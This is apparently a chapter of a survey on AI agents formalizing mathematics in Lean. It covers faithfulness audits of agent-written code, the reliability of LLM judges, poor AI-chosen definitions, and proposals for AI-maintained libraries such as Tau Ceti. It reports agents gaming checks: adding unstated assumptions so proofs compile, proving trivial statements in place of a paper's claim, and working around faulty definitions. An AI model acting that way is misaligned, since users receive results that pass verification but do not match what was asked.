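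In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) also translate the back-translation into formal language again, then use a formal tool to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this on Texas traffic and wildlife law. This check removes the judge from the final comparison, but if a model misreads an ambiguous rule the same way twice, the two versions will agree and both be wrong.

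### The audit of a numerical analysis textbook

Meek and colleagues built a system of agents, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, and used it on John Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*. Mathlib has almost none of the book's content. The agents stated and fully proved 84 of the book's 175 definitions and theorems, or 48%, and stated another 12 without finishing the proofs. The largest chapter covers Runge–Kutta methods, a standard family of step-by-step solvers. The agents formalized only 35% of that chapter, compared with over 74% of each of the others.

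Meek and colleagues then judged the Lean statements in both ways, using models from different companies. They ran the same audit on the published code from M2F and RepoProver.

| | Butcher textbook | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged directly | 95 | 1,864 | 1,438 |
| "Different" by direct judging | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| "Different" by back-translation | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Agreement between the methods | 73% | 75% | 78% |
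| "Different" by both (estimated) | 27% | 13% | 8% |

The direct judge accepted 55 of the Butcher statements as faithful or stronger, which is less than a third of the book's 175.

The last row is an estimate from the other figures. For RepoProver, the two methods flagged 18% and 19% of the statements and disagreed on 22%, so they can have both flagged only about 8%. Meek and colleagues treat the agreement between the methods as evidence that the results don't depend on one judge. The overall rates match closely, but the methods often flagged different statements.

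Three kinds of error kept recurring in the Butcher code:

- **Missing parts.** One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, and the Lean version defines only one of them.
- **Added assumptions.** One Lean theorem requires a bound on the size of a matrix, and another requires a matrix to be invertible. Neither condition is in the book.
- **Restricted parameters.** One theorem holds for a certain kind of n × n matrix, for every n. The agents proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7, so someone with an 8 × 8 matrix can't use the result.

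Lean accepts all of these.

To check the direct judge, two of the researchers graded 20 of the Butcher statements themselves. They agreed with all ten verdicts of "faithful" or "stronger" and with eight of the ten verdicts of "different". In both disagreements the judge had misunderstood a Lean convention. One of them concerned this definition, slightly reformatted here:

```lean
def PowerBounded {A : Type*} [SeminormedRing A] (M : ℝ) (a : A) : Prop :=
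  ∀ k : ℕ, ‖a ^ k‖ ≤ M
```

In the book, a matrix is power-bounded if some constant limits the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant M as an input, and a user who wants the book's version writes `∃ M, PowerBounded M a`. Mathlib definitions are often written this way, but the judge took M for an extra assumption.

The sample shows that many of the errors are real, but it is too small to give a precise rate. If one in five of the accepted statements were wrong, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 11% of the time. The researchers were also checking their own project, and they did not check samples from the other two.

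### Whether thin library coverage explains the gap

Meek and colleagues suggest that the Butcher code did worse than RepoProver's because Mathlib covers so little numerical analysis. This is plausible, since an agent that has to invent its own definitions has more chances to get one wrong. In Atlas, some agents replaced unfamiliar objects with oversimplified ones.

But coverage alone would predict a different order for the projects. RepoProver had the lowest rate of divergence, even though Mathlib already covered much of M2F's material and lacked most of the content of RepoProver's combinatorics book, as Gloeckle and colleagues intended. The explanation fits better if divergence depends on whether Mathlib has a book's prerequisites, which it did for the combinatorics book.

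M2F's figure is also hard to compare with the others. For 1,834 of its 1,864 statements, the judge compared the Lean code with a description that M2F had generated, because the published code did not include the original text. If M2F misinterpreted a theorem, the description and the Lean code could contain the same mistake, and the judge would not detect it.

Another difference is that RepoProver had reviewer agents that compared statements with the book before accepting them, while none of the four agent roles in the Butcher system had that specific job. The Butcher system also normally blocked changes that increased the total number of `sorry` placeholders, which may have encouraged agents to add an assumption when they couldn't prove something.

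RepoProver used about 15 times as many tokens as the other system, but the audit also covers about 15 times as many of its statements, so the difference in budgets matters less than it seems to. The two systems also ran on similar models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

*Paper2Lean* offers some support for the idea that prerequisites matter. It covers mathematical optimization, another field in which Mathlib lacks much of the background. The project first built a supporting library of about 48,000 lines, largely by running M2F on a textbook. Agents using GPT-5.6 Terra then formalized 20 papers, and experts judged 473 of the 494 statements (95.7%) faithful.

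All 21 unfaithful statements were in code that compiled with no `sorry`. In one, the agent assumed several facts that the paper's proof derives. In another, which also passed the system's own AI check, the agent left out the paper's claim and proved only that a property implies itself.

We can't tell how much the supporting library helped, because the models were newer than those in the Butcher project, human experts did the judging, and nobody ran the system without the library. Among the 20 papers, greater use of the library didn't predict success. The 13 papers with no errors imported an average of 7.7 of its modules, and the seven with errors imported 8.3. A better test would be to run the same system on the same text with and without a supporting library.

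### A logic textbook without Mathlib

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a textbook by Jean Gallier without using Mathlib. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 wrote most of the code, which has 85,000 lines and covers 341 definitions, theorems and other items.

Experts spent about six person-months on the project. They dealt with more than 600 recorded issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. Six person-months is about 1,000 hours, or three hours per item.

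Agents often missed assumptions that the book introduced many pages earlier, and nobody noticed until a proof failed. Some of their statements were so loose that unintended objects satisfied them, which made later lemmas trivial. The failures that took the most work to repair began with a wrong definition. Later agents worked around it instead of fixing it, and the experts then had to undo everything built on it.

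For example, the book has a rule that something holds for every x if it can be proved for a variable y that the other assumptions don't mention. An agent left out the condition on y, which comes at the end of a long definition. Without it, assuming that y is even would be enough to prove that every number is even.

Lean accepted the faulty definition because definitions need no proof. An agent then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the problem to the missing condition.

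The system also had agents look for counterexamples before relying on a statement. This catches false statements, but an agent can rule out a counterexample by adding an assumption that isn't in the book. Feng and colleagues included this in a checklist of 13 ways statements had become unfaithful. They counted a faithful statement with a `sorry` as progress and undid changes that had produced a complete proof of an unfaithful one.

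They also tested 17 models on formalizing single items from the book, given the code each item depends on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, produced code that compiled for 98.5% of the items but matched the reference version for only 18%. The automatic comparison rejects some correct alternatives, so 18% is probably too low, but the gap is still large.

### Newer models and their judges

By late 2026 the best models made far fewer translation errors, at least when Mathlib had the concepts they needed. Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate, but not prove, 227 statements from four university textbooks. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 sampled cases.

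An agent running on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87% of the statements, but only 58% passed the rule. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the rule. The agent sometimes changed a statement's meaning while fixing errors.

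One of the agent's errors was in a theorem about invertible matrices. The theorem says that a nonempty set of such matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the products and inverses of its members. The agent left out the condition that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every assumption in the Lean version. That set does not contain the identity matrix, so the Lean version is false. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

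Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each model. It had accepted 21% of its own translations under the same conditions.

Most of the remaining rejections were probably not translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 translations that had compiled but failed, and found real errors in only four. They attributed the rest to flaws in the source or mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, and this kind of review misses about one error in six. But the judge was certainly inconsistent in some cases, because Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent although GPT-5.2 had accepted one translation in each pair and rejected the other. The two translations in one pair had identical text but received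 grades of 10 and 2.

A simple formula shows why a fixed judge becomes less informative as translations improve. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all the translations are wrong, 79% of those it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%.

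This also affects the Butcher audit, where two of the ten "different" verdicts in the sample were mistakes. If that was typical and the judge missed no real differences, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the faithful statements. At the same rate, about two-thirds of its flags on RepoProver's code would be mistakes. Around 34% of the Butcher statements and 6% of RepoProver's would then actually differ from their sources. Ten verdicts are too few for a reliable estimate, but judge errors could easily account for much of the 18% flagged in RepoProver's code.

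Judges also accept some incorrect statements. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested several judges on three sets of labelled statements. GPT-5.5 accepted 64 of the 599 statements labelled incorrect (11%) and flagged 12% of those labelled correct. Their own method combines direct judging and back-translation with two mechanical checks, one for vacuous theorems and one that evaluates formulas at sample points to see whether they hold. It accepted only 22 of the statements labelled incorrect, but flagged about a third of those labelled correct.

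Some of those flags revealed labelling errors. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and experts found a defect in every one. Most of these defects were in the source text, so even a faithful translation would have been false.

Meek and colleagues did not audit any code written by people, so it's unclear how much of the divergence is specific to AI. Mei and Douglas's results suggest that mismatches were common before agents formalized whole textbooks. They checked RLM25, a 2025 collection of 617 statements from six research projects in Lean, and experts found translation defects in 184 statements (30%).

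## Choosing definitions and designing interfaces

A definition can match its source exactly and still be a poor one. Suppose a project needs even numbers and an AI agent writes this line:

```lean
def MyEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := Even n
```

`MyEven n` holds exactly when n is even, so the definition is faithful. But it duplicates Mathlib's more general `Even` and has no interface, so users have to unfold it every time they need a fact about it.

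It also blocks automation. The command `simp` simplifies a goal by finding expressions that match lemmas in the library. Many of those lemmas mention `Even` and none mention `MyEven`, so `simp` makes no progress until someone tells it to unfold the new name. Writing `abbrev` instead of `def` would have avoided this, because `simp` unfolds abbreviations automatically.

### What a poor definition costs later users

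A short lemma proving that `MyEven n` and `Even n` are equivalent fixes this example. For complicated objects, a user may have to prove a long equivalence and then carry every useful theorem from one version to the other. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) call this work transport and warn that it can be harder than redoing the theory from scratch.

Generality matters so much because theorems carry over only from general cases to specific ones, such as from all rings to the integers. If a definition is too narrow, there may be no theorems to carry over to other cases.

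Asher (2026) found an extreme case in the Fermat code by having AI agents compare parts of it with the original papers (*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*). One of the code's definitions of "modular" applies only to Frey curves, the elliptic curves that the proof builds from a supposed solution of Fermat's equation. Since the equation has no solutions, no such curves exist. The definition was a sensible choice for a proof by contradiction, but it is useless for anything else.

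The code's definition of a modular elliptic curve is more general. It requires the coefficients of a modular form to match numbers computed from the curve. The paper the agents followed uses geometric descriptions instead, and Asher's agents found no theorem in the code connecting the two. A later user who needs the geometric version would have to prove that theorem first.

The most general definition isn't always the best. It takes longer to develop, and Shum found that students had trouble recognizing familiar probability concepts in Mathlib's general definitions. Whoever writes the definition has to predict what later users will need.

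### An expert review of 62 definitions

Ilin and Nugent studied how well an AI agent makes these choices by having it formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. A sheaf attaches data to each open region of a space, such as the continuous functions on that region. Sheaf cohomology is a sequence of groups H⁰, H¹, H², … that measure the obstacles to assembling local data into global data. Grothendieck proved that, for a large class of spaces, Hⁿ is zero whenever n is greater than the dimension of the space.

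The two researchers wrote the Lean statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. The agent sent some lemmas to Aristotle. On 4 April 2026, after nine active days, the agent had a proof of about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`. Ilin and Nugent found that the proof had the right overall structure and called the result remarkable.

One of the two, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a possible library contribution. The agent had written 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer judged 61 of them poor. The good one describes how a closed subset sits inside a space. Mathlib already had the equivalent for open subsets, and the agent probably copied its interface.

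Many of the agent's definitions were too narrow. For example, it defined a finitely generated subsheaf only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, which was all the proof needed. The idea also makes sense for sheaves of rings and on structures more general than topological spaces. A human designer would have defined the general notion first and then derived convenient special cases.

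Other definitions only gave new names to existing notions. One restated that n is less than the dimension of the space, which stopped `simp` from recognizing an ordinary inequality. Another was equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` but was named `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, after the place in the proof where the agent used it. The agent also gave a new name to Mathlib's notion of height with `def` rather than `abbrev`, so it had to keep unfolding the definition to use Mathlib's theorems.

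The researchers turned the review into a checklist, and Claude and Codex worked through it for about two weeks. The same expert then reviewed the code again.

| Part of the code | Result of the revision |
|---|---|
| File organization | Fixed |
| Definitions | No noticeable improvement |
| Theorem statements | Requested changes made, but almost no useful ones found independently |
| Interfaces | Partly fixed, but too large |
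| Proofs | Better, though some files remained hard to read |

The agents did well on requests with a clear end point. Several theorems applied only to short exact sequences (a basic tool for comparing sheaves) that came from one construction, and the agents easily extended them to all short exact sequences. In other places the first version proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" because that was enough for the proof, and the agents replaced this with the stronger x = y. When asked during the review to find similar improvements themselves, they made only a few artificial changes.

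The reviewer had also asked for an interface for sheaf cohomology, which Mathlib defined but had few lemmas about. The agents moved the scattered facts about cohomology into one file, and the later proofs became much cleaner. But whenever a proof needed another fact, they added a specialized lemma for it, until the file had almost 800 lines. A person would have tried to find a small set of basic properties from which the rest follow.

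The agents did much better when asked for an interface for the dimension of a space, though the result still didn't quite meet Mathlib's standard. Ilin and Nugent take this as a sign that agents can design well when the request is specific enough. But dimension is also a much simpler notion than cohomology, which may explain the difference just as well.

The recorded Claude usage would have cost about $13,000 at the per-token prices developers pay, including about $10,000 for rereading stored text. The researchers paid for a $200 subscription instead. At developer prices, the computing alone would cost about $2.60 per line of the first version, more than three times RepoProver's price, although the $13,000 also covers the revision.

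This evidence comes from one project that used models from early 2026, and the reviewer was a co-author. Nobody reviewed a human-written first draft for comparison. The first version's faults may also reflect the task, since the researchers had asked for a proof rather than a library and had forbidden the agent to report that it was stuck. That explanation is weaker for the revision, because the agents then had a week's worth of expert criticism to follow. Ilin and Nugent make what they describe as a modest central claim, that acceptance by the kernel is an incomplete measure of quality.

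### Three definitions of a solution

In applied mathematics, the choice of definition can also decide which theorems are true. Take a metal rod of length 2 whose left end is at 0 degrees and whose right end is at 3 degrees. The left half conducts heat with conductivity 1, and the right half with conductivity 2. When the temperature u has settled, it satisfies

(a u′)′ = 0,

where a(x) is the conductivity at the point x. The quantity a u′ is the rate at which heat flows from right to left, and the equation means that this flow is the same all along the rod.

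Suppose u has slope p in the left half and q in the right half. The temperatures at the ends require p + q = 3, and equal flow requires p = 2q. So p = 2 and q = 1, and the rod is at 2 degrees in the middle.

A **classical solution** must satisfy the equation at every point, so u and a u′ both need a derivative everywhere. The correct temperature is not a classical solution because its slope jumps from 2 to 1 at the join. No other function is one either, because its slope and its flow would both have to match across the join, which is possible only if the slope is 0.

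An **almost-everywhere solution** may fail to satisfy the equation on a set of total length zero, such as a single point. The correct temperature now qualifies, but so does the straight line u = 1.5x. Its heat flow is 3 in the right half and 1.5 in the left half, so half of the heat disappears at the join. A temperature that climbs to 100 degrees in the middle and drops back to 3 also qualifies.

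A **weak solution** must pass a test that uses integrals. Multiply the equation by a smooth function φ that is 0 at both ends of the rod, and integrate by parts. This gives the condition

∫₀² a u′ φ′ dx = 0 for every such φ.

For a temperature with slopes p and q, the integral is pφ(1) − 2qφ(1) = (p − 2q)φ(1). This is 0 for every φ exactly when p = 2q, so the correct temperature satisfies the weak definition and the straight line does not.

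| Theorem | Classical | Almost everywhere | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| This rod has a solution | False | True | True |
| There is at most one solution | Easy | False | Easy once the basic theory exists |
| The rod is never hotter than its hotter end | Easy | False | True, but needs extra lemmas |
| The temperature at a single point is well defined | Immediate | Immediate | Can be hard in two or more dimensions |

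The last row is hard because weak solutions count as the same if they differ only on a set of size zero, such as a single point. To talk about the temperature at a sensor, someone has to prove that the solution has a continuous version. For materials whose conductivity varies irregularly, this follows from De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory. *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean* (2026) describes the groundwork behind its proof, which includes weak derivatives, the function spaces that go with them, and lemmas about cutting a function off at a given height, the kind used in the third row of the table.

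An agent that has to prove one device safe will probably choose whichever definition makes the proof shortest. For a rod made of a single material, that is the classical definition. A later project with two materials could not use any of the agent's theorems, even though each is correct. A well-designed library would include both the classical and the weak definition and prove that every classical solution is a weak one.

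*Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (October 2026) shows one way to limit the damage from awkward definitions. AI agents wrote the Lean version of the paper under the authors' close supervision. The code also restates the main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions, and Lean checks the proofs connecting these restatements to the originals. Later users can therefore start from the standard definitions, provided Mathlib has the ones they need.

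### Why experts call definitions the bottleneck

Many Mathlib contributors held a similar view before the Grothendieck study. In February, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users in *sloplib* what would go wrong if AI wrote a large library without the usual quality standards. Michael Rothgang replied that finding the right definitions is the hardest part of formalizing differential geometry. He also told Buran (2026), in *Autoformalization at scale*, that definitions need human review and experimentation. Rémy Degenne wondered how well AI could still prove theorems that relied on several sloppy AI-written definitions instead of Mathlib's.

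Buzzard and Chris Henson, who mostly works on computer science, disagreed about how much expert time it takes to check definitions. Buzzard thought that people must check the important ones but that this would not take very long. Henson said he spends a lot of effort on any definition he knows AI helped to write.

In an April talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) said that defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines in Lean, while defining a Riemannian manifold (a curved space with a notion of distance) took many months of thought, experiment and review. He argued that AI's successes up to then, such as sphere packing, had needed only definitions that were in Mathlib or easy to write. When he asked an AI model to define Hilbert modular forms, its first attempt was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right. By then he thought it would have been easier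 to write the definition himself.

Asher (2026), in *AI Lean definitions*, started a public trial with a harder definition, that of a reductive group. Reductive groups are symmetry groups central to modern number theory. Kim Morrison gave Claude lecture notes and Buzzard's advice on approaching the definition. A reductive group must not contain a certain kind of subgroup made of "unipotent" elements. In Claude's first draft only the identity element could be unipotent, so every group counted as reductive. Codex found this error in a review, and Claude revised the code. Buzzard then discovered that the condition meant to single out semisimple groups, a narrower class, was `True`, which every group satisfies. He did find the accompanying plan for further work coherent.

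During the trial, Matthew Ballard asked Buzzard which theorems would convince him that a definition was right. Buzzard first named the full classification of these groups, which would be a very large project. Ballard suggested looking for a smaller set of basic facts that would give people confidence.

Alex Kontorovich was more optimistic about AI. In the *sloplib* discussion he listed the steps people take: draft a definition, try some basic lemmas, change the definition if they are awkward, and reconsider its generality after the main proof. He asked which of these steps AI could not eventually learn. He also passed on an argument from Christian Szegedy, who thinks that mathematics is self-correcting. If an AI system defines a group wrongly, later theorems will fail, and the system will fix the definition, as people do. For example, in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, Mathlib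 contributors discuss repairing one of the library's definitions in differential geometry.

Some of the scepticism turned out to be wrong. In April Buzzard could see no path to formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029, and he challenged AI developers to formalize a theorem of Mazur that the proof needs. Anthropic's run that August finished the formalization, including the part of Mazur's theorem that the proof uses. The run also partly answers Degenne's question, although the agents could choose definitions that suited that one proof.

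People were still writing the definitions for general use. In August, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presented Lean statements of 50 theorems published in a leading journal since 2020. Buzzard's team had to write many new definitions to state them, and got these into Mathlib.

### Whether newer models choose better definitions

Szegedy later helped measure how often AI-written definitions cause trouble. In *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization*, Pan, Szegedy and colleagues (2026) collected 102 definitions from eight theories, including Markov chains and error-correcting codes, and 410 later results that use them, from basic properties to research theorems. Five models wrote the definitions for each theory twice. Another agent then tried to state all the results using those definitions. A set of definitions passed only if the agent could state every result faithfully without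 changing a definition or building a workaround.

| Model | Sets that passed, from the textbook's wording | Sets that passed, from clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 44% |

The standard is strict, since each theory has about 50 later statements and one problem is enough to fail. When Fable 5.1 wrote definitions from the textbook wording, only about 4% to 10% of the statements at each level had problems. This is much better than one good definition in 62, but Ilin and Nugent's reviewer judged whether each definition belonged in a library, while this test checks only whether people could state later results with it.

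The clarified wording made a large difference, but the researchers wrote it after looking at the later results, and added the edge cases and assumptions that those results would need. The text therefore already contained some of the decisions that a library designer has to make. The best models could turn those decisions into Lean almost perfectly, but were much less reliable at making them from an ordinary textbook. Fable 5.1's perfect score comes from only 16 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 90% would get 16 out of 16 about 19% of the time.

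Pan and colleagues also tested an idea like Ballard's, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Given only the definitions, it predicted correctly in 65% of cases whether a set would pass, compared with 62.5% for accepting every set. Its accuracy rose to 85% when it was also given Lean statements of some basic properties, but adding more advanced results didn't improve it further. Stating the basic properties and running the judge cost about 48 cents per set, compared with $4.32 for writing the definitions.

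This partly supports Szegedy's argument, because using a definition exposes many of its faults early. Some systems already work this way. For example, the system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) plans the concepts that Mathlib lacks, tries to prove lemmas about each and has a judge check them before other agents build on the concept. But Pan and colleagues tested whether a judge can spot bad definitions, not whether agents can then repair them. Agents in the Grothendieck project failed at repair, as did RepoProver's agents when they found counterexamples to their own lemmas.

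AI reviewers have done worse at judging whether code is ready for Mathlib. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested them on real contributions that had compiled. Some were in the form that Mathlib accepted, while others were later revised or never accepted. Codex, running on GPT-5.4, correctly approved 92% of the accepted versions but recognized only 12% of the others as not ready. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 52%, about what random guessing would achieve. Some of the later revisions may have been minor, and the model is now several generations old.

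Axiom Math makes the strongest claim for newer systems. According to Mehta, its chief executive, Carina Hong, says that the agents behind the Stacks Project formalization developed taste on their own after early lessons from an expert. The reviews for StacksCore will test this claim, although the people who wrote the Stacks Project had already chosen its concepts and their level of generality.

Pan and colleagues tested only theories close to what Mathlib already has. They excluded any that depended on a large missing theory, which would have ruled out stochastic control. *AutoformBench* (November 2026), a benchmark on building missing theory, gives agents each problem in a separate workspace. Its developers next want to test whether agents can identify when several problems need the same missing theory and build it once in a form that works for all of them.

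## Libraries that AI writes and maintains

A poor definition causes few problems until somebody has to build on it, and the next user may well be an AI agent. An agent that can search millions of lines, prove a bridging lemma in minutes and repair whatever breaks might work well enough with a badly designed library. If so, Mathlib's reviewers spend much of their time on qualities that only human users need.

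### Mathlib's review queue

Anyone can review a contribution to Mathlib. Experienced reviewers can recommend it to the maintainers, but only a maintainer can accept it. In slides for a seminar at the University of Bonn, Michael Rothgang counted 650 contributors and 53 of these reviewers, including 26 maintainers. Programs called linters enforce a common style and warn about fragile proofs and unused assumptions, so people can concentrate on design. Reviews also teach newcomers how to write good Lean.

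GitHub, the site that hosts Mathlib, numbers each contribution, which gives a rough idea of how many arrive. A screenshot from July 2025 or later in Baanen and colleagues' paper includes number 27,933. The Lean community's *Maintainers page* for 13 May 2026 lists number 37,406. That is at least 9,473 new numbers in at most ten months, or more than 30 a month for each maintainer. Some of them are bug reports or abandoned contributions, so the reviewing load is smaller than this.

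This work now has some funding. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive 10m from XTX Markets founder Alex Gerko*, Gerko's donation supports both the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and a new Mathlib Initiative. The Initiative aims for a response within a week in 90% of review rounds, though a contribution can go through several rounds.

Mathlib's maintainers also track technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create work later. A script counts the known shortcuts every week and reports how each contribution would change the total. People tend to fix what the script counts, so the community keeps a separate list of problems that are hard to measure, such as a confusing arrangement of folders.

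### The sloplib debate

In February 2026, Buzzard asked other Lean users about a "sloplib" that would take on this debt deliberately. AI would add badly written mathematics to a copy of Mathlib and keep the copy working with new versions of Lean. The proofs might be ten times as long as an expert's, and many definitions would be unnecessary, but the main theorems would have complete proofs. Buzzard wanted to know how such a library would fail, though he wasn't proposing to build one, and he assumed there was enough money to keep the AI running.

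Buzzard argued for a sloplib because it could add definitions faster than Mathlib. AI was already solving some of Paul Erdős's problems in Lean, but it could not attempt the main problems of the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, because nobody could state them in Lean. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every field. He thought adding them would take at least several years in Mathlib and perhaps several months in a sloplib.

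Joseph Myers objected that the excess length could multiply. If AI writes ten times too many lines per lemma and ten times too many lemmas, the result is 100 times too long, and a theory with n levels could be 10ⁿ times too long. Anne Baanen expected that compiling the library would take a lot of powerful computers. Matthew Ballard pointed out that long proofs also make AI models perform worse, because the models have to read too much irrelevant text.

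Alex Meiburg thought bad definitions would spread. He imagined an AI system adding a definition called `greatestTwinPrime` that has nothing to do with twin primes, and later systems building more nonsense on it. He thought the experiment would need people to check at least that each definition was meaningful. Martin Dvořák suggested allowing only new theorems about Mathlib's existing definitions, but Jireh Loreaux replied that such a library would not get very far.

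Terence Tao gave an example where a restriction like Dvořák's had worked. The Equational Theories Project determined which of more than 4,000 algebraic laws imply which others. It settled 22 million possible implications by proving or disproving about 600,000 directly in Lean and combining those results to get the rest. Automated provers and brute-force searches did almost all of the work, and few of the proofs are interesting to read. But every result has the form "law A implies law B" or its negation, so the project didn't need a new definition for each one.

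Markus de Medeiros described a less successful case from Iris-Lean, a project that translates a library for verifying programs from another proof assistant into Lean. Someone had used AI to work far ahead of the main project, in stages that built on one another. The AI code was about ten times as long as the original, while the human-written parts were about as complex as the original. Some of the early stages looked acceptable, but the later ones were full of huge proofs, and de Medeiros planned to redo the work himself.

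Other objections were about the effect on people. Chris Birkbeck worried that if AI had "already done" a theory, nobody would clean it up for Mathlib because they would get no credit. Filippo Nuccio feared losing the shared knowledge of how to formalize mathematics, which people acquire by contributing to Mathlib and having others criticize their work. Patrick Massot said the prospect was a dystopia even if AI could write a better Mathlib than people. He does pure mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it with others, and he said his argument didn't cover software verification and other practical uses. Nuccio's objection matters more for safety proofs, because somebody still has to recognize a bad definition.

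The Fermat formalization has since tested some of these predictions. Its code has many of the faults that Buzzard listed, but the agents still built a very deep proof on it. The excess length did not multiply as Myers feared. Seven levels with a factor of ten each would have made the code ten million times too long, but the whole proof has only 13 million lines. Baanen's worry about compiling was justified, since the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

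### The "merely true" proposal

In late 2025, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted rules for a library like this, which they called "merely true" because its contents would only have to be true. Morrison said in February that they had never launched it. The blogger thequantummilkman quotes the rules in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*.

The library would accept any Lean code that compiled without errors, `sorry` or added axioms, as long as it came from an account with an identifiable owner. No person would review contributions. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work, and those who got into edit wars would face longer and longer suspensions.

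Under the most unusual rule, whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would save a copy of the library before updating it and delete every file that no longer compiled. AI agents could then repair and restore the deleted files. Floris van Doorn loved this rule. He expected it to remove most AI-written files at each update. He thought this would show which systems write robust proofs and give developers broken ones to practise on.

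thequantummilkman would rather replace broken proofs with `sorry`, because deletion could make large parts of the library vanish. The risk depends on how much the files rely on each other. Lean has a new release about once a month, and moving the Fermat code forward by three releases changed 26% of its main proof files, or roughly 10% per release. Suppose each file has a 10% chance of breaking, independently of the others. A file that uses only Mathlib survives an update 90% of the time. A file that also depends on 20 others survives only if all 21 do, which has a probability of 0.9²¹, or about 11%. Van Doorn assumed that most files would not depend on one another. That may be fine for a collection of separate results, but a theory like stochastic calculus has many layers.

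### How Tau Ceti works

Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is a more ambitious experiment. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are developing it with academic and industry groups. The aim is one coherent library, written entirely by AI, that other projects can build on. Tau Ceti's documentation describes the process:

1. People write a roadmap for an area of mathematics, mostly in ordinary language with a little Lean, and other people review it. They may use AI to help.
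2. A program called a worker chooses a task for an AI agent. By default it chooses repairs and reviews before new mathematics, and avoids tasks that somebody else has claimed.
3. The agent writes the code and submits it. A contribution can add at most 3,000 lines and can't depend on another one that is still waiting for acceptance.
4. Automatic checks compile the code and run Mathlib's linters.
5. AI reviewers judge it against rubrics, which are written instructions for assessing one aspect each. They can approve the code, ask for changes or block it, and the agent can revise it and ask for another review.
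6. The system tests approved code again, including for added axioms, and merges it.

People write the rubrics, which cover criteria such as correctness, reuse, generality, interface design, naming and proof quality. The instructions are deliberately adversarial and tell reviewers to look for unfaithful or vacuous statements and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", where an agent moves a difficulty elsewhere without solving it. People can report problems in the mathematics but leave the repairs to AI.

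Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions wherever they apply. Its organizers won't submit its code to Mathlib, so the project adds nothing to Mathlib's queue unless Mathlib's contributors choose to adapt the code, which they are free to do. The organizers also leave it to human-written libraries to make mathematics clear. Tau Ceti depends on the expertise that Nuccio worried about, because if people stopped working on Mathlib, there would be no new design decisions to follow.

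The organizers write that AI-made definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy", but they expect trust to grow as agents prove more theorems about a definition and connect it to other subjects. This expectation is close to Szegedy's argument that mathematics corrects itself. Pan and colleagues give it some support with their finding that a judge spots bad definitions more reliably when basic properties are stated with them. The organizers are also working on tools to help people check long chains of definitions.

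Other projects give reasons for doubt. RepoProver's AI reviewers approved two wrong definitions. In the Grothendieck project, an expert judged 61 of 62 definitions poor, and a detailed checklist did not noticeably improve them. Tau Ceti uses newer models, though, and its roadmaps let experts influence the design before an agent writes anything. Its organizers have also built prototypes for comparing the quality of reviews, with people and AI as judges, so they may be able to measure whether their rubrics work.

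### Tau Ceti's progress so far

Tau Ceti's documentation lists six roadmaps. One is on partial differential equations and could give the library the theory of weak solutions that a model of heat or air flow needs. The other five are in topology, algebra and number theory. None covers stochastic calculus or control theory, so an applied group that needed those subjects would have to write a roadmap and get it accepted.

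The Lean FRO's plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes further work on the library and its roadmaps. Neither that plan nor the documentation states how many lines Tau Ceti has or how much of the theory of partial differential equations is finished.

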